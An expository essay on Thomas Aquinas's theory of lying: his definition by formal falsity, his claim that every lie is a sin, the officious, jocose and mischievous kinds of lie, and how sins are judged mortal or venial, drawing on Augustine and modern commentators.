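# Officious, jocose and mischievous lies in Aquinas, and the line between venial and mortal sin

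## What Aquinas counts as a lie and why he forbids every one

Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225–1274) was an Italian Dominican friar and theologian, and one of the main sources of Catholic moral teaching. He held that every lie is a sin, even one that saves an innocent life, but that lies differ greatly in gravity. Some are mortal sins, which destroy a person's love of God and neighbour. Most lies told to help or to amuse are venial sins, lesser faults that leave this love in place. He discusses lying in question 110 of the second half of the second part (II-II q.110, *Lying*) of the *Summa Theologiae*, a large theology textbook that he began in the 1260s and left unfinished. Each question is divided into articles. An article asks a yes-or-no question, then gives several objections, which are arguments for the answer Aquinas will reject. He next briefly cites an authority on the other side, usually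 Scripture or an early Christian writer, gives his own answer, and replies to each objection. The opinions in the objections are therefore not his, and he often leaves a distinction that his answer needs for one of the replies.

The ban was more than eight centuries old by Aquinas's time. Augustine (354–430), bishop of Hippo in North Africa, weighed both sides of the question in *On Lying* (*De Mendacio*), written in about 395. Many years later, some Catholics proposed posing as Priscillianists to expose the sect, which thought it right to hide its beliefs by lying. Augustine rejected the plan in *To Consentius, Against Lying*. If we may lie to catch liars, he asked, may we also rob to catch robbers? Augustine held that some acts are sins in themselves and that no good purpose makes them right. He granted that a man who steals out of pity is less wicked than one who steals out of greed, but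 wrote that "it does not follow that any is good, because one is worse". According to the philosopher Christopher Tollefsen, who defends the ban today, almost every significant theologian of the Western Church followed Augustine for at least the next thousand years. In *Lying and Christian Ethics*, Tollefsen calls this position the "absolute view".

### Three kinds of falsity

In the first article of question 110, Aquinas distinguishes three kinds of falsity in an ordinary lie. The statement is false (material falsity), the speaker wills to state something false (formal falsity), and the speaker wants somebody to believe something false (effective falsity, because deception is the characteristic effect of a false statement). Aquinas defines a lie by formal falsity alone. To lie is to willingly state what one believes to be false, whether or not it is actually false. He thinks the Latin word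 *mendacium* comes from speaking *contra mentem*, against one's mind, which fits this definition.

For Aquinas, the intention to deceive completes a lie but is not part of what makes it one. He compares a lie told without that intention to a heavy body held up by force, which is still heavy although it does not fall. Readers of the older English translation of the *Summa Theologiae* can easily miss this point, because in one place it renders *voluntatem falsum dicendi*, the will to say something false, as "the will to deceive", which Aquinas was leaving out of the definition.

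In *De Mendacio*, Augustine left open whether a lie depends on the will to say something false, the will to deceive, or both. He imagines two men who know that robbers hold a certain road, each speaking to a traveller who distrusts him. The first, a protector, says that the road has no robbers, expecting the traveller to conclude that it has and stay away. The second, a betrayer, says truthfully that there are robbers, so that the traveller will take the road and fall into their hands. If a lie is a statement by someone who wills to say something false, the protector has lied. If it is a statement by someone who wills to deceive, the betrayer has. If a lie takes both, neither man has lied, and if either is enough, both have. Augustine would say only that a falsehood told with intent to deceive is certainly a lie, and that whether nothing else is one "is another question". Aquinas quotes the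 certain part as his authority in the first article, then answers the open part. He holds that the protector is the liar, although at first sight, as Augustine remarks, the protector has done the traveller good and the betrayer has sinned.

In *Aquinas on the Nature of Lying*, Brower (2023) puts Aquinas's definition into modern form. A speaker asserts a proposition *p* if and only if he performs some observable action with the intention of expressing that *p*. He lies if and only if he asserts *p* and believes that *p* is false. The action need not be speech, since Aquinas holds that a man who nods to signify something false is also lying. An animal's alarm call asserts nothing, because the animal reveals the danger by instinct, without intending to.

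Brower uses an example set in 1942 to argue that a lie need not be materially false. Nazis looking for Jews come to a man's door, and he tells them that there are none in the house. He believes this is false because he is hiding a family there, but the family has just left without his knowledge, so what he says is true. Formal falsity is still present, because he willed to state what he took to be false, and so is effective falsity, because he wanted the searchers to believe it. On Aquinas's account he has lied, and the truth of his words is accidental to what he did. Brower argues that the man did not merely try to lie, because lying is a voluntary act within our control, and whether he lied would be a matter of luck if it depended on the family still being in the house. Conversely, a neighbour who sincerely tells the searchers that the house is empty while the family is in the attic says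 something false but does not lie. Aquinas treats broken promises in the same way. Someone who makes a promise and means to keep it has not lied if he later fails to do so, though he may have broken faith.

So material falsity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a lie. It is harder to say whether a lie requires effective falsity. Brower argues that it does not. He imagines a guilty defendant who believes that the judge and every juror know he is guilty but will convict him only if he confesses. The defendant says "I am innocent". He cannot be trying to deceive anyone, since he thinks that is impossible, but he means to express that he is innocent, which he believes is false. Brower thinks that he has plainly lied, and so has a child who shakes her head when her parents ask whether she stole some gum, even though she knows that they know. Many philosophers would disagree. On the account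 of assertion derived from Paul Grice, to assert something is to try to give the hearer a belief, or at least some evidence for one, so the defendant and the child assert nothing. Brower replies that the Gricean account gets such cases wrong, though he admits that intuitions differ. Ordinary usage seems to support him, since few parents would hesitate to say that the child had lied.

Brower also holds that effective falsity is sufficient for lying, so that anyone who asserts something with the intention to deceive is lying. His example is Abraham, who in Genesis fears that men will kill him for his wife and tells a king that Sarah is his sister. She was his half-sister, so the words were true, and Aquinas follows Augustine in saying that Abraham concealed the truth without lying. Brower argues that if Abraham did mean to deceive, he meant the king to gather that Sarah was not his wife. He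 would then have conveyed a falsehood through a true statement, as someone who answers an invitation to the cinema with "I've got to work" conveys that he can't come. Brower concludes that Abraham would have lied, because an indirect assertion is still an assertion.

That handles many misleading truths, but it is hard to see how it handles Augustine's betrayer. He tells the traveller that there are robbers on the road and relies on the traveller to disbelieve him, but he does not convey, even indirectly, that there are none. Either the betrayer has deceived without lying, or the claim that effective falsity suffices needs some restriction. With that reservation, Brower's results are as follows.

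| Kind of falsity | What it consists in | Necessary for a lie? | Sufficient for a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | The statement is false | No | No |
| Effective | The speaker intends to produce a false belief | No | Yes, according to Brower |
| Formal | The speaker wills to state what he believes to be false | Yes | Yes |

Tollefsen concludes that a lie takes assertion in a stricter sense than mere "saying", because if asserting were just acting with the intention of expressing a proposition, an actor speaking his lines on stage would seem to be lying. Aquinas has a basis for excluding the actor, since he holds, again following Augustine, that a figurative statement states what its hearers ought to understand by it. By the same reasoning, an actor states nothing on his own behalf when he speaks his lines.

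### Object, end and circumstance

To explain why lying is wrong, Aquinas relies on a general theory of good and bad acts, set out earlier in the *Summa* in the question titled *The Goodness and Badness of Human Acts in General*. An act's moral character depends on its object, its circumstances and its end. The object is what the person does, and it determines what kind of act it is. Using one's own property, for example, is a good kind of act, and taking what belongs to another is a bad kind. The circumstances are the surrounding facts, such as the time, place and manner. They are to the act roughly what shape and colour are to a man, though a circumstance that sets the act against reason can also change its kind. The end is the person's purpose in acting.

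An act can have a good object and a bad end, as when someone gives alms out of vanity, or a bad object and a good end, as when someone steals in order to give to a poor man. Aquinas judges both acts bad, because an act is good without qualification only if its object, circumstances and end are all in order. He takes the rule from Dionysius, an early Christian writer: "Any single defect is a cause of badness". Most of the severity of Aquinas's position on lying comes from this rule. A reader who thinks the good and bad features of an act should be weighed against each other will disagree with him about acts in general, not only about lying.

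A lie is opposed by its object to the virtue of truthfulness, which Aquinas discusses in *Of Truth*, the question just before the one on lying. He distinguishes the truth of a thought or statement from the truthfulness of a person, which is a settled habit of saying what is true. Truthfulness is a moral virtue and has a mean. A truthful person tells the truth when and as he ought, and one can fail by revealing one's affairs at the wrong time as well as by hiding them. The virtue does not require people to say everything they know. Brower remarks that a truthful person could presumably take a permanent vow of silence without losing it.

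Aquinas treats truthfulness as a secondary virtue attached to justice. Like justice, it concerns other people and sets up an equality, here between signs and the things they signify. It falls short of justice in the strict sense because people owe one another the truth as a moral debt, not a legal one. This debt arises because human beings are social animals who owe one another whatever keeps their society going, and they could not live together unless they believed one another.

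### The argument that every lie is a sin

With these pieces in place the argument of the third article is short. It runs, in a slightly rearranged order:

1. Words are by nature signs of what the speaker thinks.
2. To signify by words something that one does not have in mind is therefore unnatural and out of order, and the disorder lies in the object of the act.
3. No end and no circumstance can make an act good if its object is bad.
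4. Every lie signifies by words what the speaker does not have in mind. So every lie is a sin.

The premise about words comes from Augustine, who writes in *The Enchiridion* that speech was given to man so that one person could make his thoughts known to another, and that using it to deceive is a sin. Aquinas agrees about the purpose of speech, but for him the misuse is saying something contrary to what one thinks, which is how he defines a lie, rather than deceiving. Brower's defendant therefore sins by saying that he is innocent, even though nobody in the courtroom believes him.

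None of the four steps refers to harm, and the fourth objection in the article is directed at this omission. According to the objection, when we cannot avoid every evil we should choose the lesser one, as a physician cuts off a limb to save the body. Putting a false opinion into someone's head does less harm than killing or being killed. On this reasoning, a man may lie to keep one person from committing murder and another from dying.

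Aquinas grants the comparison of harms but denies that it settles the question. A lie is a sin because of the harm it does to one's neighbour, but also because it is disordered in itself, and nobody may use a disordered act to prevent a harm. Just as one may not steal to give alms, one may not lie to rescue another person from any danger whatever, although one may prudently conceal the truth. Aquinas does not say what is wrong with the surgical analogy, but his theory supplies an answer. Cutting off a diseased limb is not a bad kind of act, because the surgeon is treating a body and accepts a loss in doing so. The objection works only for someone who already thinks that a lie is bad only because of its results.

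Augustine also defends this refusal by arguing that if we ought to commit a smaller sin whenever someone would otherwise commit a larger one, then anyone can make us do anything by threatening to do worse. This is a real difficulty for anyone who accepts the objection as a general rule, but less of one for someone who would make an exception only for lies told to save lives.

Aquinas says that stealing to give alms is wrong, though perhaps not when someone is in dire need, because then "all things are held in common". On the natural reading, this leaves the ban on theft intact, because in extreme need the owner's claim to his bread no longer holds against the starving man, so taking it has a different object. But if need can change the object of taking bread, why can't it change the object of speaking falsely to a murderer? The seventeenth-century Protestant jurist Hugo Grotius argued roughly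 along these lines. According to Tollefsen, he counted a false assertion as a lie only if the hearer had a right to the truth. Vincelette (2017), in *On the Warranted Falsehood, or in Defense of the Grotian Qualifier*, defends this position against Tollefsen. Aquinas's definition leaves no room for it. Other people's need can change whose bread it is, but the relation between a speaker's words and his own mind is the same whoever is listening. This reply is consistent, but it depends entirely on the premise that words are by nature signs of thought.

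### Whether speech has a purpose that a lie violates

Janet E. Smith, a Catholic moral theologian, attacked that premise in *Fig Leaves and Falsehoods*, part of an exchange that ran through 2011 in the American religious journal First Things. She traces Aquinas's case to his Aristotelian view that every thing and every action has a purpose and that acting against that purpose is wrong, and she compares it with his treatment of sexual acts. She rejects his account of what speech is for. In the version of her argument at the Catholic Education Resource Center, she also denies that lies always damage society and insists that she is not arguing from consequences.

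The objection has two parts. The first is that people use speech for many things besides disclosing their thoughts, such as comforting, amusing and protecting, and it is not obvious why disclosure should override the rest. The second is that, even if speech had a single purpose, acting against a natural purpose would not be enough to make an act a sin. A man who walks on his hands uses them for something they are not made for, and no one thinks him wicked. Catholic moralists have also seen this weakness. Francis J. Connell's 1958 manual, quoted in Feser (2012), presents the argument from the purpose of speech as one that "some theologians" use. Feser, a philosopher, strongly disagrees with Smith but agrees with her that orthodox theologians have defended the minority view and that the Church has not condemned it.

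The best answer is that Aquinas was not arguing from a misused faculty. Tollefsen thinks those who read him that way have misunderstood him. In First Things' *The Case Against False Assertions*, Tollefsen and Alexander Pruss start from assertion rather than speech in general. To assert something is to disclose both how the world is and what is in one's own mind. Other uses of speech, such as telling a story or asking a question, do not compete with this because they are not assertions. The virtue in *Of Truth* explains why this disclosure matters. It serves trust among people, and it serves integrity, which is showing oneself in speech as one is. Egerton's *A Thomist's guide to lying* (2022) adds support from modern philosophers of language, some of whom hold that language could not work without a rule that assertions be true. He points out that liars exploit this rule, since a lie would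 gain them nothing if hearers did not expect speakers to follow it.

This deals well with the point about many purposes, and it doesn't condemn walking on one's hands, which betrays nobody's trust and misrepresents nothing about the walker. It is less convincing as a ground for a ban without exceptions. Smith would say that a lie to the 1942 search party damages no trust worth having, and here she has the better argument, at least for the single case. Integrity is a stronger ground, because the man at the door presents himself as thinking what he does not think, whoever the searchers are. But someone could accept that and still hold that saving a family's lives justifies a small loss of integrity. To rule this out Aquinas needs step 3, and Tollefsen accordingly gives a chapter of his book to the general claim that some kinds of act are never to be done. Tollefsen also adds truth and religion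 to the goods that a lie violates. Coyle (2025), in *On the Ethics of Lying*, tests seven philosophical grounds for the ban and one theological ground against the case of the Nazis at the door. He thinks only one of the philosophical grounds permits the lie, but he judges the theological ground the strongest of the eight.

If the premise holds, a lie that sends an innocent man to the gallows contains the same disorder as a lie about liking a present, because in both the speaker's statement is at odds with his mind. Something else in the act must make the first lie so much worse.

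## The three kinds of lie, sorted by purpose

Part of the difference is the liar's aim. The gallows lie was meant to bring about a man's death, while the lie about the present was meant to please whoever gave it. In the second article of question 110, Aquinas asks whether it is enough to divide lies by aim into three kinds. People tell officious lies to help someone or prevent a harm, jocose lies to amuse or please, and mischievous lies to harm someone. "Officious" here has the old meaning "obliging", and the modern translation in *Lying* uses "useful" instead.

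Aquinas considers three objections to this list. The first is that it sorts lies by their intended effect, which seems to be outside the act itself. The second is that Augustine counted eight kinds, and the third is that Aristotle counted two, boasting and irony. Aquinas keeps all three lists because he thinks they divide lies in different respects.

### Three divisions of the same lies

Only the division into boasting and irony concerns lies simply as lies. Aquinas treats truth as a kind of equality, which a statement can miss by going beyond the truth, as in boasting, or falling short of it, as in irony. "Irony" here means running oneself down, not sarcasm. Aquinas does not excuse it even in someone trying to avoid pride. He argues in *Question 113* that one should not commit one sin to escape another, and he quotes Pope Gregory the Great on the "reckless humility that entangles itself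 with lies".

We can't tell how bad a lie is from whether it overstates or understates the truth. A pilot who claims to have landed in worse storms is exaggerating, but he might do so to calm a passenger, to amuse his crew or to get a job he isn't fit for.

Aquinas uses the threefold division to compare these lies as faults. An intention to harm someone makes the fault heavier, and an intention to bring about some good makes it lighter. If the good is a pleasure, the lie is jocose, and if it is something useful, the lie is officious. This also answers the objection about intended effects, because Aquinas can agree that formal falsity, not purpose, makes a statement a lie, and still hold that the purpose changes how much blame the lie deserves.

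Some of Aquinas's predecessors did not separate so clearly whether a statement is a lie from how much blame it deserves. According to Dedek's *Moral Absolutes in the Predecessors of St. Thomas*, Albert the Great, who taught Aquinas, held that only a mischievous lie is a lie in the full sense. Alexander of Hales, a Paris theologian of the previous generation, called malicious lies lies without qualification and jocose lies lies only in a certain respect. Such language suggests that a milder lie deserves less blame because it is less of a lie. For Aquinas, a man who denies hiding a family to protect them has lied as completely as a swindler, so the lighter blame he deserves does not show that he didn't really lie.

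The most general division sorts lies into eight kinds by their purpose, whether or not the purpose affects the blame.

### Where the threefold list comes from

Aquinas takes the three kinds of lie from a gloss, a standard medieval note on a passage of the Bible. The gloss is on Psalm 5:7, "Thou wilt destroy all that speak a lie," and it distinguishes lies for someone's safety or convenience, lies in fun and lies out of malice. Aquinas later cites it for the view that the verse, which seems to condemn every liar, refers only to mischievous lies.

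The idea goes back to Augustine's commentary on the psalm, which says that lies told in joking or for a neighbour's good are faults, but not grave ones. Peter Lombard, whose twelfth-century *Sentences* became the standard theology textbook, begins his treatment of lying with this passage. The passage's example of a lie without malice is that of the Hebrew midwives in Exodus, who lied to Pharaoh to save newborn boys.

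The list also appears alongside church law in a medieval entry on lying, published as Dallas Medieval Texts' *Lie (Mendacium)*. The entry sets out the three kinds and cites chapters on lying from Causa 22, question 2 of the *Decretum*, the main collection of medieval church law, which the jurist Gratian compiled in about 1140. It attributes the jocose lie to levity and the officious lie to a kind of piety, because an officious lie injures no one and does somebody good. One of the cited chapters opens with the worst of Augustine's eight kinds, the lie in religious teaching, so readers of church law had material from both lists. A note to the entry quotes a tidier version by the theologian Hugh Ripelin of Strasbourg, in which the mischievous lie harms, the officious lie helps and the jocose lie delights.

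### How Augustine's eight kinds fit under the three

Aquinas fits Augustine's list into the threefold division and finds that Augustine had already listed the kinds of lie from most to least grave.

| Augustine's kind of lie | Kind in the threefold list | Effect of the purpose on blame |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A lie in religious teaching | Mischievous | Raises it most, because sins against God are always graver |
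| 2. Harms someone and helps no one | Mischievous | Raises it |
| 3. Helps one person by harming another | Mischievous | Raises it less, because the liar also means to help |
| 4. Told purely for love of lying and deceiving | None | Neither raises nor lowers it |
| 5. Told from a desire to please | Jocose | Lowers it |
| 6. Harms no one and saves someone's money | Officious | Lowers it further |
| 7. Harms no one and saves someone from death | Officious | Lowers it further still |
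| 8. Harms no one and saves someone from bodily defilement | Officious | Lowers it most |

The lie told for love of lying is the only one that fits none of the three kinds. Aquinas says that it has its own quantity of blame, "without addition or diminution". It is the baseline for how much blame a lie deserves when the liar has no further purpose. He adds that such lies come from habit, and cites Aristotle's remark that the habitual liar enjoys lying itself.

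This liar's love of deceiving does not by itself make his lie mischievous, because the harm that makes a lie mischievous has to be more than the false belief itself. If being deceived were harm enough, almost every lie meant to deceive would be mischievous, including the midwives' lie to Pharaoh, and the threefold division would collapse.

The medieval entry published in Latin as Dallas Medieval Texts' *Mendacium* draws the line differently. It defines mischievous lies as those against God in the Church's teaching, against a neighbour in a criminal matter, or against oneself, out of sheer lust for lying, and it holds that mischievous lies are mortal. A man who makes up stories about his travels for the love of it would then be in mortal sin, whereas on Aquinas's scheme his purpose adds nothing to the blame. Aquinas's scheme seems more sensible here, because a taste for lying, though a bad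 trait and perhaps a worse one than a passing wish to please, is not a wish to hurt anybody.

### The better the purpose, the lighter the blame

The order of the last four kinds follows from Aquinas's explicit rule that a lie deserves less blame the better the good the liar intends. A useful good is better than a pleasure, bodily life is better than money, and moral uprightness is better than bodily life. A lie that saves a man's life is therefore less blameworthy than one that saves his money, and both are less blameworthy than one that only entertains him.

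The rule concerns the good intended, so a lie told to save a life presumably deserves the same light blame even if the rescue fails. Aquinas ranks kinds of lie, not particular lies, and he doesn't say how much lighter one kind is than the next. The article doesn't explain how to compare a lie that saves someone a penny with one that cheers up a dying child.

For Aquinas, a good purpose lessens the blame for a lie but never removes it. Exodus says that God rewarded the Hebrew midwives, and an objector infers that their lie was no sin. Aquinas replies that God rewarded their fear of him and the goodwill that led them to lie, but not the lie itself.

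The *Summa fratris Alexandri*, a large compilation that Alexander of Hales and his fellow Franciscans had practically finished by 1245, defended the ban on lying by weighing goods against each other. As Dedek reports, it argues that a new good can sometimes outweigh the evil of taking another's property, but that nothing can outweigh the defect of truth in a lie, because truth is nobler than money or mortal life. The difficulty is that some other goods are also nobler than mortal life. On whether one may lie to keep a neighbour from mortal sin, the compilers report that some authors allow it for ordinary people but not for the spiritually perfect, and that others allow it even for the perfect. Aquinas ranks the goods in much the same way, with virtue above life and life above money, but he uses the ranking only to measure blame, so the lie that protects virtue is the least blameworthy on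 his list but still a sin.

William of Auxerre, who taught in Paris early in the thirteenth century, held that the blame for a life-saving lie depends on the liar's own attachment to temporal things. On this view, a perfect man should not care about such things, so he sins if he lies to save a life, and whether the sin is venial or mortal depends on how strong and disordered his love of them is. An imperfect man, who is less free from such love, may lie. Aquinas's rule depends instead on what the liar is trying to protect, and it seems the better guide. William's account makes a rescuer's blame depend on how much he loves earthly life, which is odd when he is trying to save someone else's.

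The top of Aquinas's ranking is hard to accept as it stands. He ranks a lie that prevents a rape as less blameworthy than one that prevents a murder, because it protects the victim's uprightness of virtue. But a person who is forced has done nothing wrong and loses no virtue. Medieval writers may have feared that the victim would consent, which is the concern in the *Summa fratris Alexandri* when it discusses whether a man may lie to save his own chastity. Aquinas can consistently rank the danger of being drawn into sin above death, but his reason does not apply if the only danger is violence.

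### Lies with mixed purposes

Suppose that a woman who loves her brother falsely accuses a stranger so that a court will acquit him. Her lie is mischievous on Aquinas's scheme, even though she has nothing against the stranger, because she helps her brother by harming the stranger. Her wish to help lessens the blame, so this kind of lie is less serious than one told from pure spite. But any intended harm makes a lie mischievous, even if the benefit outweighs it.

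If the ranking held in every case, a lie that costs one man a small fine and saves another man's life would be worse than a lie told for the love of lying, and few people would agree with that. Aquinas may have meant only to rank the kinds of lie, allowing particular lies to depart from the order, but he doesn't say so.

The classification also depends on exactly what the liar intends. Suppose the man hiding a family tells the searchers that the fugitives ran to a neighbour's barn. He expects them to break down the barn door, but the broken door does nothing to save the family, and he would be just as pleased if they found the barn open. His lie is therefore officious. If he had told them that the neighbour was hiding the fugitives, so that they would arrest the neighbour and stop looking, it would be mischievous.

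Later Catholic writers often defined the officious lie by the absence of harm. In his Catholic Encyclopedia article *Lying*, T. Slater says that an officious lie injures nobody. He then argues that in practice every lie injures somebody, because lying destroys mutual confidence and a habit of harmless lies soon spreads to harmful ones. If he is right, no actual lie fits his definition of an officious one. Aquinas's division avoids this problem because a lie told in order to help is officious whatever it later does to public trust.

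### Lies told to spare oneself

A man claims to have read a book that everyone else at the table has read, because he would be embarrassed to admit that he hasn't. He isn't trying to harm, amuse or help anybody else. Lies like this must be among the most common, but it is not obvious which of the three kinds they belong to.

The Latin of the second article leaves a little room for an officious lie told to protect oneself. Aquinas writes that the officious liar intends *iuvamentum alterius vel remotio nocumenti*, "the help of another or the removal of harm". *Alterius*, "of another", goes with the help, and the phrase does not specify whose harm the liar wants to remove. The older English translation removes this ambiguity with "to save him from being injured", where "him" is the other person. But when Aquinas discusses Augustine's list, he says that in all the officious kinds the liar intends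 something useful to another. On balance, then, the officious lie of question 110 is a lie for somebody else's sake.

Aquinas discusses self-serving lies in a sermon on the eighth commandment, translated in *Catechetical Instructions*. He begins with two kinds of lie that are mortal, lies in matters of faith and lies told to wrong a neighbour. He then turns to people who lie "for their own advantage" and distinguishes several motives. Some lie out of humility, for instance by confessing to sins they have not committed. Some lie out of shame, like the person in his example who says something false in good faith, discovers the mistake and is too embarrassed to take it back. Others lie to get or escape something. After these, he mentions people who lie to benefit others and people who lie in play.

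In the sermon, lying to spare oneself embarrassment forms its own group outside the threefold list, and is not among the lies that Aquinas there calls mortal. The Latin text, *Collationes in decem praeceptis*, calls the motive *verecundiae levitas*, the lightness or triviality of shame. The sermon is weaker evidence than the *Summa*, because it survives as a *reportatio*, a listener's record, and a preacher's list need not be a careful classification. Still, it shows that Aquinas had noticed such lies and did not simply call them officious.

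Later Catholic teaching did call these self-protective lies officious. Slater's definition includes the "lie of excuse", and the catechism of Pope Pius X, in *The Eighth Commandment*, defines an officious lie as a false statement "to benefit oneself or another without injuring anyone else". This fills the gap but changes the purpose that defines the class. In Aquinas, an officious lie deserves less blame partly because it shows some care for a neighbour, and the man who pretends to have read the book shows none. His lie still aims at a good, which is to avoid humiliation. By the rule that a better purpose lowers blame, it should therefore fall a little below the baseline, though not nearly as far as a lie that saves somebody's life. If he protects himself by shifting the blame to someone else, as when a servant breaks a window and accuses the cook, the lie is mischievous.

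### Whether a joke can be a lie

The jocose lie raises a different difficulty, because it is hard to see how a speaker has lied if everyone can tell that he is joking. Near the start of *De Mendacio*, Augustine says that jokes are not lies and have never been counted as lies, because the joker's tone and mood make it plain that he means no deceit. Augustine leaves open only whether perfect people ought to joke in this way.

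William of Auxerre reached the same result from the definition of a lie. He defined a lie as a false statement made with intent to deceive. The falsehood is like the lie's matter, and the intent is like its form, which makes it what it is. Someone who tells a jocose lie wants to amuse, not deceive, so the form is missing, and William concluded that a jocose lie is not properly a lie. Hugh of St. Cher, a Dominican who taught in Paris shortly afterwards, used the same analysis to clear logicians who state falsehoods as an exercise. Alexander of Hales was more cautious, noting that a joker runs the risk of deceiving someone even without intending to.

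Aquinas cannot argue as William did, because he leaves the intent to deceive out of his definition of a lie. In the third article of question 110, an objector argues that lies are sins because they deceive, and that nobody believes a jocose lie, so some lies are not sins. Aquinas grants that the speaker of a jocose lie does not intend to deceive, and that the way he tells it deceives no one. He replies that it is still deceptive by the kind of act it is, just as a heavy body is still heavy when someone holds it up. For the same reason, he does not need Alexander's point about risk.

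The same reply also contains the principle about figurative speech that excuses the actor, and this seems to undo the argument. Someone who says he could eat a horse states only that he is very hungry, so he has not lied. By the same principle, a joker whose manner makes clear to everyone that he is joking would seem not to lie either.

The best defence of Aquinas's claim is probably that a figure of speech has a true meaning behind the literal one, and some jocose lies do not. An angler tells his friends with a straight face that a pike towed his boat across the lake. They don't believe him, but his words have no other meaning. If he means to present the story as true, he has asserted a falsehood, which on Brower's reading of Aquinas is a lie even without any intent to deceive. If he is only performing, as an actor does, he has asserted nothing. Many tellers of tall stories are surely performing,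 so this defence works only by limiting Aquinas's claim to a few jokes. Slater accepts the same limit when he writes that what someone says "merely and obviously in joke cannot be a lie".

Stewart Clem goes further in *Lying and Truthfulness* (2023). According to Atkins's (2024) review, Clem argues that Aquinas's jocose lies do not include jokes, which are figurative speech and involve no sin. On Clem's reading, Aquinas means boasting, an idea he takes from Aristotle. Atkins finds this intriguing, since making oneself look better than one should is arguably the most common reason for lying. Pretending to have read a book would then count as a jocose lie.

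The claim about jokes is well founded because it follows from Aquinas's own principle about figurative speech. The claim about boasting is less convincing. In the second article, Aquinas puts boasting in the division of lies by their nature and the jocose lie in the division by blame. He could easily have said there that they were the same thing if he thought so. A boaster also usually wants people to believe him, whereas Aquinas says that a jocose lie is not told to deceive. In the Latin sermon, the last group of liars lie *propter ludum*, "in play", though the English version has "only out of vanity", which may seem to support Clem. Aquinas's reason for avoiding these lies is that the habit could lead to mortal sin.

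Aquinas's descriptions of the jocose lie do not quite fit together either. In the second article it is Augustine's lie from a desire to please, which would cover an insincere compliment, and a compliment works only if the other person believes it. In the third article it is a lie that nobody is supposed to believe. If obvious jokes belong to the class, the rule about purposes has the awkward consequence that a joke that fools no one would deserve more blame than a lie that deceives someone to save a friend's money, because pleasure is a lesser good than usefulness. That is a further reason to think Clem is right to leave jokes out.

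## What separates mortal from venial sin

A lie is more or less blameworthy depending on its purpose. But for Aquinas, a venial sin does not become mortal simply by getting a little worse, because the two differ in kind. He explains this difference, which applies to every sort of sin, in the first half of the second part of the *Summa* (I-II).

### Death and sickness

Aquinas holds that people who act deliberately always act for some last end, something they think will satisfy them completely. A miser's last end might be money. The true last end of human beings is God. Charity, the love of God and of one's neighbour for God's sake, directs a person's life towards him. Most everyday choices concern means to this end and not the end itself.

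In question 72, *Of The Distinction Of Sins*, Aquinas considers whether mortal and venial sins belong to different species because they deserve different punishments. He answers that punishment cannot determine the species of a sin, because a judge imposes it and the sinner does not aim at it. The difference in punishment must therefore follow from some difference in the sins, and Aquinas finds it in two sorts of disorder. One destroys the principle that keeps a thing in order, while the other disturbs only what depends on that principle. An animal dies when it loses its vital principle. If it keeps that principle but its humours (the fluids on which medieval medicine thought health depended) are out of balance, it is sick and can recover by its own vitality, which a dead animal cannot do.

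Aquinas makes the same point about reasoning. If a geometry student accepts the axioms but makes a mistake in a proof, his teacher can use the axioms to show him where he went wrong. If he rejects the axioms, the teacher has no way to correct him. In action, the last end has the role that first principles, such as axioms, have in reasoning. Someone who sins mortally turns away from the last end and so loses what he needed to correct himself. Someone who sins venially goes wrong about the means but keeps the end, so he can still use it to correct himself.

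In question 88, *Mortal Sin and Venial Sin*, Aquinas calls mortal sin irreparable and venial sin reparable. He means that mortal sin cannot be repaired from within, since God can repair any disorder of the soul, as he can cure any disease. Aquinas holds that mortal sin deserves eternal punishment because it is irreparable in this way, while venial sin deserves only temporal punishment.

A single mortal sin destroys charity, whereas one outburst does not permanently destroy a man's patience. *The Theology of Venial Sin*, a modern article that defends Aquinas's account, explains the difference by where charity comes from. People acquire patience by practice, so it can survive an act contrary to it. Charity is a gift that God continually gives, and a person who chooses a sin over God's friendship puts an obstacle in its way. Venial sin puts up no such obstacle. In question 89, *Of Venial Sin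 In Itself*, Aquinas says that venial sin does not destroy or reduce charity, but only hinders a person from acting on it.

Aquinas uses the comparison with reasoning to argue that angels cannot sin venially. Human beings reason from principles to conclusions in steps, and can think about a conclusion without thinking about its principles. An angel, in his view, sees the conclusion in the principles. It likewise considers a means only as serving an end, so it cannot go wrong about the means unless it has already gone wrong about the end. Good angels therefore do everything out of charity, and fallen angels sin mortally in everything they do of their own will. Human beings can sin venially because they can attend to something they want without considering how it bears on what they want most.

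### Three senses of "venial"

"Venial" comes from *venia*, the Latin for pardon, and Aquinas separates three reasons for applying the word to a sin.

A sin, even murder, is venial by its outcome (*ex eventu*) if God forgives the sinner. In this sense, Ambrose, the fourth-century bishop of Milan, said that every sin becomes venial through repentance.

A sin is venial by its cause (*ex causa*) if something about how it came about, such as weakness or ignorance, lessens the guilt. Such a sin is only partly pardonable, so calling it venial does not show that it leaves charity in place. One objector uses this sense to argue that mortal sins are those committed out of malice and venial sins are those committed out of weakness or ignorance. Aquinas replies that the argument holds only for sins that are venial by their cause.

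A sin is venial by its type (*ex genere*) if the act, judged by its object, does not destroy the sinner's ordering to the last end. Aquinas contrasts "venial" in this sense with "mortal". Blasphemy and perjury are mortal by type because they are contrary to the love of God, and homicide and adultery are mortal by type because they are contrary to the love of one's neighbour. Idle conversation and too much laughter involve some disorder but are not contrary to the love of God or neighbour, so they are venial by type.

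A person can sin mortally without intending to reject God. Aquinas argues that choosing something incompatible with charity already shows that the person loves it more than God. An adulterer may feel devout throughout the affair, but he has put it before God by choosing it. Aquinas is answering an objector who suggests that the same act could be mortal for someone who loves the thing he wants more than God, and venial for someone who loves it less.

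### How a sin can move from one class to the other

Whether a sin is mortal or venial depends on both the type of act and the state of the person who does it. A sin that is venial by type becomes mortal if the sinner makes it his last end, or if he does it in order to commit a mortal sin, as when a man starts an idle conversation to lead to adultery. A venial type of lie becomes mortal in the same ways, though some lies are mortal for other reasons.

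A circumstance can make a venial sin mortal only by adding a different kind of wrong. Aquinas illustrates how a circumstance adds a new wrong with a man who sleeps with a woman who is not his wife, which is an offence against chastity. If she is someone else's wife, he also commits an injustice against her husband, and the sin becomes adultery. Repeating or prolonging a sin does not add a new kind of wrong. If an angry man wants only to annoy somebody slightly with a joking remark, his anger does not become mortal however long it lasts, unless something else, such as contempt, is added.

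Conversely, a sin that is mortal by type can be venial because the person did not deliberate. Aquinas's example is a sudden movement of unbelief. A flash of murderous anger is likewise venial while it is only a sudden impulse. If the person then considers it and consents, the consent is a new act and a mortal sin. The impulse itself does not become mortal, because a moral act is one act only as long as the will behind it stays the same.

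A mortal sin therefore becomes venial only by losing the deliberation that makes it fully a human act. Nothing the sinner adds to it can make it venial. A man who chats idly while committing fornication, for example, makes his sin slightly heavier by adding a venial one.

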